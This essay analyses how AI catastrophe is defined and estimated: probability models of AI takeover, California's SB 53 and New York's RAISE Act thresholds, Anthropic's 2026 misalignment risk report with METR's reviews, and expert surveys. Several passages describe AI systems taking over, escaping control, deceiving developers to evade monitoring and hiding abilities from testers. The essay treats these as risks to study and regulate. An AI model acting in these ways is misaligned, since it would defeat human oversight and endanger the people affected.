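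Users can also weigh the six-step argument against general considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom. Participants in a workshop on the model suggested giving these considerations as much weight as the argument. They thought the trillion-dollar threshold in premise 4 was a poor fit for a quiet takeover by manipulation and economic pressure. They also worried that a model about power-seeking systems would miss catastrophes caused by rapid technological and social change without any single bad actor.

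### A fault tree, and the missing clock

Carlsmith's premises run forwards from the technology to the disaster. Barrett and Baum's earlier paper, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), uses a fault tree, which works backwards from the disaster to its causes. The top event is a major global catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than humans. It happens only if such an AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity and its actions are unsafe.

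Each half needs three further conditions. The AI gains its advantage if runaway self-improvement is possible, if someone builds a system capable of it, and if containment fails. Its actions are unsafe if humans try and fail to give it safe goals, if it does not make its own goals safe, and if nothing deters it. Because all six conditions are necessary, blocking any one prevents the catastrophe.

Barrett and Baum then attached interventions to the parts of the tree they would affect. Review boards could stop dangerous projects before anyone builds the system, safety research could make the system's goals safer, and other measures could confine it or use one AI to restrain another. Carlsmith's report leaves interventions out, so Barrett and Baum's older model is closer to a tool for making decisions, but it has no probabilities. In some places they did not know whether safety requires several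 measures together or just one, so they drew a logic gate labelled "AND/OR?".

Barrett and Baum also declined to define catastrophe, except to assume for the model that losing control of humanity's destiny is not catastrophic in itself. If an AI took over against everyone's wishes and then governed kindly, their top event would not have occurred, but Carlsmith would almost certainly call the takeover an existential catastrophe. Barrett and Baum maintain that such moral questions do not affect their modelling. That is true of the tree's structure, but anyone estimating the probability of "actions are unsafe" would have to answer those questions first.

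Neither model includes when events happen, and timing can change the estimate. As an invented example, suppose a multiplied chain gives a 9% chance of catastrophe, assuming that no reliable way of aligning AI arrives in time. In the worlds where disaster is on its way, it would strike in 2045, 2055 or 2065, with equal probability. A solution that removes the danger arrives in 2050, 2060 or 2070, also with equal probability and independently. The solution's middle date is five years after the disaster's, but the solution still comes first in three of the nine combinations, which lowers the risk to 6%. A careful forecaster could allow for this when answering premise 3 or 4, but the model has no separate step for it, and two forecasters may handle it differently without noticing.

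### Catastrophe models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models still multiply. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses four probabilities, beginning with the chance that anyone develops transformative AI and the chance that it takes over. A takeover ends in extinction or permanent disempowerment unless the AI is both well aligned and corrigible, meaning that people can still correct it:

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

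In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive. Scientists may never manage to build extremely powerful AI, or governments may ban it. If it is built, its goals may be compatible with human survival, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals are not. Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail. If each has a 50% chance of working, given that the previous ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 90% each it is 0.01%, and at 10% each it is about 66%. They argue that keeping the total below 5% requires considerable confidence. Someone who gives the first two protections a combined 80% chance of working must give the last two a combined chance of more than 75% if the first two fail.

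Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds time into the structure. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The central quantity is a hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens now if it has not happened already. In words:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

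State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given ability in use, and step hazard is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause stops the step hazard but not the state hazard, which falls only as safety research continues. In Gan's baseline, a year of this research cuts the hazard at every later level of ability to about 36% of what it would have been. The monthly hazards add up to a total *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). For example, a steady hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an *H* of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

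Gan uses the model to compare policies for two rival countries. The last column shows what happens if the takeoff takes twice as long at full speed.

| Policy | Catastrophe probability, 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| The leader pauses alone, at the best moment | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

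Gan describes these numbers as illustrative. The model assumes a 75% risk for a single frontier at full speed and 40% under strict safety rules, both judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 2.3% therefore deserves little trust as a forecast. The ranking of the policies is more reliable, because it is the same in both columns even though one of the probabilities more than quadruples.

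These models share the label "catastrophe" but define it differently:

| Model | What counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | Undefined, but losing control is not enough | No fixed date |
| Carlsmith | Unintended disempowerment that drastically reduces the value of the future | Until 2070 |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | The user chooses |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of personal autonomy, but not political control by AI alone | A few thousand years |
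| Gan | Catastrophic failure or loss of control | The takeoff period |

A world in which AI systems govern but people remain free in their private lives would count as a catastrophe for Gan but not for Cappelen and colleagues. An earlier paper by Gan, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), defines catastrophe more narrowly, as an irreversible loss of control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating such probabilities either, so readers can learn very little from comparing one model's 5% with another's 80%.

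In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) split existential catastrophe into human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, and decline to estimate a probability for any of them. In their view, multiplying factors such as capability and autonomy in a single formula hides the differences between routes to disaster, because a factor essential to one route may be irrelevant to another.

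### Which policies the probability can rank

An overall probability of catastrophe isn't enough to rank strategies. As Cappelen and colleagues point out in a footnote, a decision-maker needs the probability *given* each strategy, and an overall forecast already includes a guess about which strategy people will adopt. Carlsmith's 5% is an overall forecast, so using it to choose a policy requires estimating how each option would change the probabilities of his six premises.

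When a model multiplies a chain of probabilities, halving any one of them halves the result. Better alignment techniques that cut the probability of premise 3 from 40% to 20% would therefore reduce the final probability as much as better emergency responses that halved the probability of premise 5. An analyst can then look for the premise whose probability is easiest to halve.

Real policies often affect several steps at once, sometimes in opposite directions. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody is alarmed enough to ban further development, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. In their case with four protections, each has a 50% chance of working, which puts the risk of destruction at 6.25%. If the safety technology raised the chance of successful oversight to 60% but lowered the chance of a ban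 to 35% (both invented numbers), the risk would rise to 6.5%.

By that measure, letting the city burn would be better than preventing the accident. Cappelen and colleagues do not claim this, and they acknowledge that preventing an accident also prevents its direct harm. But a model whose only outcome is existential catastrophe counts the city's deaths only through their effect on the chance of a ban, which is a good reason not to base the decision on the model alone. Laws and company rules often use thresholds much lower than existential catastrophe, measured in deaths or dollars.

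### Policies whose effects do not show up

The probability of catastrophe also does not measure how well survivors live. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes three ways to avoid doom: the world may never develop transformative AI and carry on much as before, it may develop the technology without an AI takeover and grow faster, or a well-aligned AI may take over and bring great abundance. All three count equally as survival. A tax or property law that determined whether a few people or everyone shared in the new wealth would not change p(doom) unless it also changed the risk of disaster. Survivors' quality of life affects p(doom) only if it is bad enough to count as a catastrophe. Whether the outcome variable should include differences above that threshold is a separate question.

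A model's end date can hide other effects. Suppose a treaty delays APS systems from 2060 to 2075 and does nothing to make them safer. Carlsmith's probability for 2070 would fall almost to zero, although the treaty would only have moved the danger past the end date. Gan's takeoff period ends much sooner. Gan stipulates that, in the baseline, both countries' hazards stop as soon as either one reaches the final level of ability, yet the state hazard of having such a system in use would presumably continue. A policy that got the world through the takeoff but left a barely controlled system running everywhere would therefore score too well. Cappelen and colleagues avoid this problem by looking thousands of years ahead, but a ban on powerful AI then has to last that long to count as a success.

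Limiting the outcome to catastrophes with a particular cause can be as misleading as limiting it to a short period. Carlsmith's estimate excludes catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong *people*. Putting all advanced AI under one government might lower the estimate by reducing the number of careless developers, while making a permanent dictatorship more likely.

Models that end in the probability of catastrophe also leave out the benefits lost when AI isn't built. If nobody ever builds APS systems, premise 1 is false and Carlsmith's product is zero, which is the best possible score. Barrett and Baum caution that a good outcome from superintelligent AI could matter as much as a bad one, partly because it might help with other global catastrophic risks. A modeller can include that help by counting catastrophes from every cause. If AI adds 5 percentage points of risk but lowers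 the risk from pandemics and nuclear war by 3, the net increase is about 2. This total still excludes benefits such as cured diseases and higher incomes. Gan needed more than a probability to model whether two governments would keep to a pause, and gave them payoffs that include the losses from delay and the value of strategic control.

### The case for a single narrow outcome

Defenders of the narrow outcome can reply that every model leaves things out, and that people can at least agree on this outcome when it means extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a one-sentence statement from 2023 that ranked the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed it without having to agree on what a good future would look like.

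A narrow event with a date is also easier to estimate and eventually to check. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that many readers, or their children, could expect to see the claims confirmed or refuted. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step towards disaster needs its own evidence, since proof that AI can cause severe disruption does not show that it can cause extinction. Researchers can study whether a safeguard fails under pressure, but they have no comparable way to study how good civilisation will be in the distant future. A modeller who includes that quantity may add more guesswork than information.

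This reply is stronger for some decisions than for others. The probability of catastrophe may be all a company needs to choose between two ways of monitoring a deployed system, if their costs and benefits are similar. But if governments use it to choose between a 36-month pause and a permanent ban, the ban will score better as long as it holds, however much good the technology could have done.

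## Laws and company rules that count deaths and damage

California law defines an AI catastrophe as one that causes more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold is far below existential catastrophe, which is an advantage for legislators because casualties and dollars are natural attributes, which everyone interprets the same way. Investigators can count them after an accident without first agreeing on what humanity's potential is. The conditions lawmakers attached to these numbers matter about as much as the numbers themselves.

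### California's definition and New York's near-copy

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. It applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies.

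The enacted text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two results. One is that more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury. The other is property damage or loss of more than a billion dollars. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

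- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risk from information that people could get elsewhere in much the same form, and risk from the federal government's lawful activity.

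Serious injuries count equally with deaths in the first result, although summaries, including the one from Brookings, often shorten it to "more than 50 deaths". An incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would qualify. The statute sets a separate limit for each result and does not combine them. An incident with 40 deaths and $900 million of damage therefore falls below both limits, although most people would consider it worse than $1.1 billion of damage with nobody hurt. A value model of the kind Keeney recommends would need a trade-off between lives and money.

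It also defines severity much more exactly than likelihood. One company could in good faith read "foreseeable and material" as one chance in a hundred, and another could read it as one in a hundred thousand.

The list of conduct also excludes a good deal. Suppose a criminal gang directs an AI system step by step through an attack on a payment network, and the attack costs 3 billion dollars. The second item on the list seems not to apply because people supervised the attack, and neither do the other two. Yet human attackers with AI help are central to the quantitative models of cyber risk described below.

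New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a different outcome, "critical harm". The earlier bill, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, defined this as 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least a billion dollars in damages. SB 53 also once had a threshold of more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final New York version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewritten text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition almost word for word. Neither law counts a fall in the value of shares as property damage.

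Halving the number from 100 to 50 probably changes little in practice. A pathogen that could kill 51 people could usually kill 101.

Both states set a lower threshold for reporting. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The term includes any loss of control of a frontier model that causes a single death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is harmed, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Like the US air regulators who used parts per million, the legislators cared about deaths but wrote part of the rule about something that happens earlier and that a company can observe.

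### Definitions in Europe, in companies and in Congress

The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without giving a number of deaths or dollars. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely. The Code of Practice, which tells developers how they can comply, names four systemic risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists the traits that the Code uses to identify such risks, including speed, a tendency to cascade, and being difficult or impossible to reverse.

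A European regulator can therefore consider harms that California's definition doesn't cover, such as the manipulation of voters. But two experts could disagree about whether the same event was "significant".

Companies have set their own thresholds, some of them much higher. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. An incident with 60 casualties would count under California's SB 53 but not under OpenAI's definition. In its June Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) recommended that national legislation use a definition in line with the one in SB 53.

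| Definition | People | Money | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in property damage | One incident, three kinds of conduct |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | |
| *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* | Several million killed, for example | None | Or severe disruption of the global order |
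| EU AI Act | None | None | Significant impact that can spread widely |

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the three main proposals would each create a regulator able to block dangerous models. The definition would then matter more than it does under SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish and report. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked Anthropic draft that varied one of the three proposals, the FRONTIER Act, and would have overridden much state law. If Congress passed a similar bill, the federal wording could matter more than California's or New York's.

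### Expected damage and the chance of crossing a line

None of these definitions includes a method for estimating the risk. Jackson and colleagues draw on a workshop with 22 experts to compare two proposed methods. Their comparison covers only cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some forms of loss of control.

The first proposal, the scenario method from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimates expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. Analysts first choose representative scenarios by attacker, target and method, and use historical data to estimate what each parameter would be without AI. They then show experts an AI system's results on relevant tests and ask how much a system with those results would change each parameter. To reflect the experts' uncertainty, a computer repeatedly draws values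 from the range of their answers and produces a range of yearly losses.

The invented attack from earlier costs 20 million dollars a year (200 attempts, 5% of them successful, at 2 million dollars per success). If experts think a new AI system would raise the attempts to 300 and the success rate to 8%, the expected loss becomes 300 × 0.08 × 2 million, or 48 million dollars, of which 28 million is due to the AI. Better defences that returned the success rate to 5% would cut the total to 30 million, while deterrence that returned the attempts to 200 would cut it to 32 million. The defences are therefore slightly more valuable in this example, if both measures cost the same.

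Jackson and colleagues expect that as attackers use AI routinely, it will become harder to establish a baseline for what attacks would look like without it. Sources also differ widely on how much damage past attacks did, so it is difficult to test a model against them.

The second proposal estimates the probability of crossing a threshold, and uses a Bayesian network to do it. This is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, plus a table for each variable giving its probability under every combination of its causes. Suppose the question is whether an AI-enabled attack will do more than a billion dollars of damage this year. There is a 30% chance that attackers have a highly capable AI system and a 40% chance that defences are weak. If both are true, the chance of crossing the line is 20%. It is 2% if only the attackers' AI is strong, 1% if only the defences are weak, and zero otherwise.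 If the two causes are independent, the total is

0.3 × 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.01 ≈ 3%

But defenders might use the same AI system to repair their software. If that cuts the chance of weak defences to 20% whenever attackers have the system, the total falls to about 2%. The network can include this dependence, but most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified.

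A regulator could, for example, require an audit or a pause in deployment if the resulting probability exceeds 2.5%. The method would therefore suit a law like SB 53, whose definition already sets a severity threshold and lacks only a probability. But the tables grow quickly. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, nearly all of them guesses. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it is poorly suited to modeling an arms race in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

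The two outputs can rank the same risks in opposite orders, as three invented cases show.

| Risk | Losses in a year | Expected loss | Chance of a single incident above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 100 incidents of $30 million each | $3 billion | About 0% |
| Attack on a power grid | 2% chance of losing $5 billion | $100 million | 2% |
| Worldwide banking failure | 0.5% chance of losing $1 trillion | $5 billion | 0.5% |

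Fraud has 30 times the expected loss of the grid attack, but it counts for almost nothing on the threshold measure because no single fraud comes close to a billion dollars. The banking failure has 50 times the expected loss of the grid attack but is only a quarter as likely to cross the threshold. An official who could eliminate just one of the three would choose the banking failure if judging by expected loss and the grid attack if judging by the threshold measure.

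The threshold measure counts every loss below the threshold as zero and every loss above it as equal. Expected loss avoids both problems, but the rarest case can dominate it. If the true chance of the banking failure is 0.05% rather than 0.5%, its expected loss drops from 5 billion dollars to 500 million, well below that of fraud. Nobody has the data to tell those two probabilities apart. Expected loss also treats a trillion-dollar loss as exactly a thousand times as bad as a billion-dollar loss, though the larger one might destroy the institutions that would pay for recovery.

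Reporting both is sensible. A scenario model that simulates individual incidents already produces the full distribution of losses, so calculating the chance of exceeding any given threshold takes almost no extra work.

Both methods also depend on what counts as one incident, and neither state's law defines "a single incident". If one AI system runs the same scam against 100 banks in a week, a lawyer could argue that this is one incident or 100. If each bank loses 30 million dollars, the number of incidents determines whether the state classifies the scam as a catastrophe.

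### What "low" meant in Anthropic's 2026 risk report

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August 2026 report set out three ways Anthropic's models could lead to catastrophe. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists them as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The list is not meant to be exhaustive. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk as low, up from "very low" in February.

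The report covered the period up to 15 July. Its misalignment section dealt mainly with two models, Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased internal system that was slightly more capable overall. The rating is based on expected harm, which is roughly how much catastrophic damage these models' misaligned behaviour would do and how much of it the company's safeguards would prevent.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models have strong abilities they hide from testers. It thinks severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed is "very unlikely", and it rates the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts as low. It thinks safeguards would probably stop catastrophic harm from the context-dependent kind, but would be only "somewhat likely" to stop it from the pervasive kind. For the worst case, Anthropic therefore relies more on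 the misalignment not existing than on safeguards catching it. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that relevant abilities may change suddenly with scale.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but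 made no redactions.

How long a low rating lasts depends largely on the reason for it. If a model is safe because it is well aligned, there is some hope that a successor trained in the same way will be too. But a rating that is low only because the model isn't capable enough to do much damage is out of date once a much stronger model arrives. METR's review came out three months after the July date.

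A second METR review applies two outcome variables to the same systems. It covers automated research, where the concern is that AI could take over much of the work of improving AI and speed up progress faster than people can manage. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold is useful only if a company reaches it before the danger becomes high.

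Readers could easily take the "low" misalignment rating to cover more than it did. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that most press coverage led with that rating, while the section on weapons disclosed a problem the article considered more serious. For about eleven months, until April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the contractor chats. The misalignment rating was not meant to measure this, and a count of deaths would also miss it unless one of the chats contributed to an attack.

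A low risk rating for one company also doesn't mean that the total risk across companies is low. Ten developers might each defend the word "low" for models that carry an independent 1% risk of catastrophe in a year (an invented figure), but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%.

### Where the thresholds work and where they fail

A count of casualties and damage is a good outcome variable for deciding whether to release a model. A developer can ask how much a new filter lowers the chance of a mass-casualty attack and get relevant evidence within weeks. It would be unreasonable to ask the developer to estimate the filter's effect on the value of the next million years.

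In New York, the attorney general can seek up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones when a company fails to publish or report, makes false statements, or breaks its own safety framework. The act sets no fine for causing 51 casualties, though other laws might. Its harm threshold determines what companies must write about, and the enforceable duties are to write it and follow it. This limited approach can be justified because a legislature can verify a missing report far more easily than a probability.

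The largest omission from these laws and rules is slow change. Suppose ministries, banks and courts hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, each time because the system does the job better. Twenty years later, people can no longer take back control of those decisions. There was never an incident, a casualty or a damaged building, and every developer complied with SB 53 throughout. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats gradual loss of control as a separate catastrophic risk from sudden loss of control, and notes that leading AI companies' capability assessments typically focus on weapons, cyberattacks and *sudden* loss of control.

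Lock-in can fall outside SB 53's definition in the same way. A government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove might never injure 50 people in one incident, and SB 53 explicitly excludes risks from lawful activity by the US federal government. The EU's criteria are better here because they include irreversibility and manipulation, though a regulator would struggle to prove in court that a slow political change was irreversible.

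A company can reasonably leave these outcomes out. By Keeney's test of controllability, an objective should fit what the decision-maker can affect, and no single release determines how much of a society's decision-making people hand over to machines. This defence is much weaker for a legislature, which can decide how courts and ministries use AI, and which may come to treat the definition in its best-known AI law as a complete list of AI risks worth worrying about.

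It is easier to fix the way a single threshold treats events far above it. Under such a threshold, a model with a 1% chance of killing 60 people scores worse than one with a 0.9% chance of killing a billion, although the expected deaths are 0.6 and 9 million. Using several thresholds would correct most of this. A company might accept a yearly chance of one in a thousand of more than 50 casualties, one in a million of more than 50,000, and much less for anything larger. SB 53 already mentions "multiple-tiered thresholds" for capabilities, so adding tiers for harm would be a small step. According to Jackson and colleagues, Touzet and colleagues go further and want firm guarantees against events that are unacceptable whatever their benefits, with probabilities for the rest.

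Every year from January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. This requirement does not include the definition of catastrophic risk.

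## Surveys that asked experts about several outcomes

Accident records can't provide the frequency of an event that has never happened, so people who model extreme risks often ask experts for a probability instead. Several surveys have asked the same group about more than one outcome, and the answers show how much an estimate depends on the outcome in the question. In one case, the choice of outcome even changes which danger ranks highest.

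### Five grades of long-run result

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the second and third waves. In October 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15%) took part. Unlike Carlsmith's reviewers, most had no special interest in AI risk, and only about 10% had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon". The 2023 figures show what researchers thought three years ago, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

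The survey asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. The question gave rapid growth in human flourishing as an example of an extremely good outcome and human extinction as an example of an extremely bad one. This five-point scale is a coarse constructed attribute for long-run value.

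The median probability was 10% for an extremely good result and 5% for an extremely bad one. The mean for an extremely bad result was 9%. Most respondents (64%) gave some probability to both extremes. Most (68%) also thought good results were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists, or about a third of the whole sample, gave an extremely bad result at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good result at least a 5% chance.

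The label "optimist" already involves a choice of outcome, because it depends on whether good results are more likely than bad ones, not on how good or bad they would be. Someone who expected a 60% chance of a mild improvement and a 20% chance of extinction would count as an optimist.

Suppose one respondent gives the five grades, from best to worst, probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and another gives them 5%, 20%, 40%, 30% and 5%. A model whose outcome variable is the probability of catastrophe gives the same result for both, 5%. If the grades score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 (invented numbers), the first respondent's expected score is 0.9 and the second's is −0.1. But if the worst grade scores −30, the first respondent's expected score drops to −0.5, which is worse than a neutral result. Expertise in AI doesn't help anyone choose between −2 and −30, so a survey of AI researchers can't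 settle that choice, or whether to use such a score at all.

Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability experts gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, while the median for an extremely bad one stayed at 5%. Anyone who tracked only the extremely bad outcome would have missed this drop in optimism.

### Three wordings of one disaster

Grace and colleagues also randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

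| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause the disaster, so the second probability shouldn't be higher than the first, but its median is twice as high. The difference is smaller than it looks because people answer in round numbers. A shift from 47% to 51% in the last column is enough to move the median from 5% to 10%, and a shift of that size could be chance. Naming a cause may also make the disaster easier to imagine.

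The means are harder to explain. The mean answer was 16.2% for the first wording and 9% for an "extremely bad" result, even though only the second question assumed that very capable machines would exist. The format may be responsible, since people who have to fill five boxes may put less in the last one. Or some respondents may think that humanity could lose power permanently without the result being extremely bad, which is the disagreement about values in Carlsmith's sixth premise. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

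Grace and colleagues take the similar medians as a sign that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents had in mind involved extinction or disempowerment. But the *FAQ* acknowledges that literal extinction's share of the probability is unknown and may be low, partly because some respondents wrote in other risks. "Researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" is therefore a poor summary of the survey.

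A different prompt can move some people's estimates much further. In an earlier study, Karger and colleagues gave college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than under the usual wording. AI Impacts replies that only one study has found this effect, and that a person who meant 0.0001% would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. This reply seems to defend the claim that many researchers see a serious risk, but it gives less support for using exactly 5% in a model.

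Self-selection is less of a concern because the invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median for extinction or disempowerment as everyone else.

The survey also covered nearer harms. It asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% for worsening inequality. When the scenarios are ranked by the share of respondents who chose "extreme", a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals comes seventh. A scenario can deserve concern because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both. The answers don't distinguish these reasons, so a modeller can't treat them as probabilities or as severities.

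The respondents also disagreed about the best speed of AI progress. When asked which speed over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 35% chose slower than the current speed, 27% chose the current speed and 39% chose faster.

### Counting the dead and the survivors

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used much sharper definitions. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive. The 169 participants included specialists in several risks and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record on mostly short-range questions about politics and economics. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, gives these median forecasts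 for AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The specialists' estimate of the risk by 2100 is between five and six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. How far apart the groups appear therefore depends on which outcome is reported.

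The definition has a larger effect on the superforecasters' medians for other dangers. Participants gave the figures for pathogens in a separate survey after the tournament.

| Danger, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |

In these forecasts, nuclear weapons are nearly twice as likely as AI to cause mass death, but AI is five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The same people made both sets of forecasts at about the same time, so the order can reverse without any disagreement about facts. Based on these numbers, a government would start with nuclear weapons if it wanted to prevent mass death, and with AI if it cared only about extinction.

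Even so, participants did not allocate resources strictly according to their probabilities. The organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and, in a world that had so far spent nothing on preventing catastrophes, a budget of $50 billion. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except in the superforecasters' final answer on the $50 billion, where nuclear risk came first. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters thought AI was underfunded at the time, which would be a reason to give it extra money even if another danger deserved more in total.

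Neither definition includes disempowerment. If AI systems took permanent control of the world and left eight billion people alive, the outcome would count under the AI Impacts question but under neither of the tournament's definitions. Some of the forecasters' scepticism was specific to killing everyone. They argued, for example, that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach them. That is a good argument against the population falling below 5,000, but it doesn't address the risk of a takeover. The specialists' 3% and the AI Impacts median of 5% are estimates of different outcomes with different deadlines, so their closeness is little evidence that the two groups agree.

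The deadline had a large effect on the superforecasters' estimates. Those who answered the later survey had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. Assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2070, they put it at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The specialists' corresponding estimates were 2%, 6% and 7%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group materially changed the other's views over months of argument, and suspect that people were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed.

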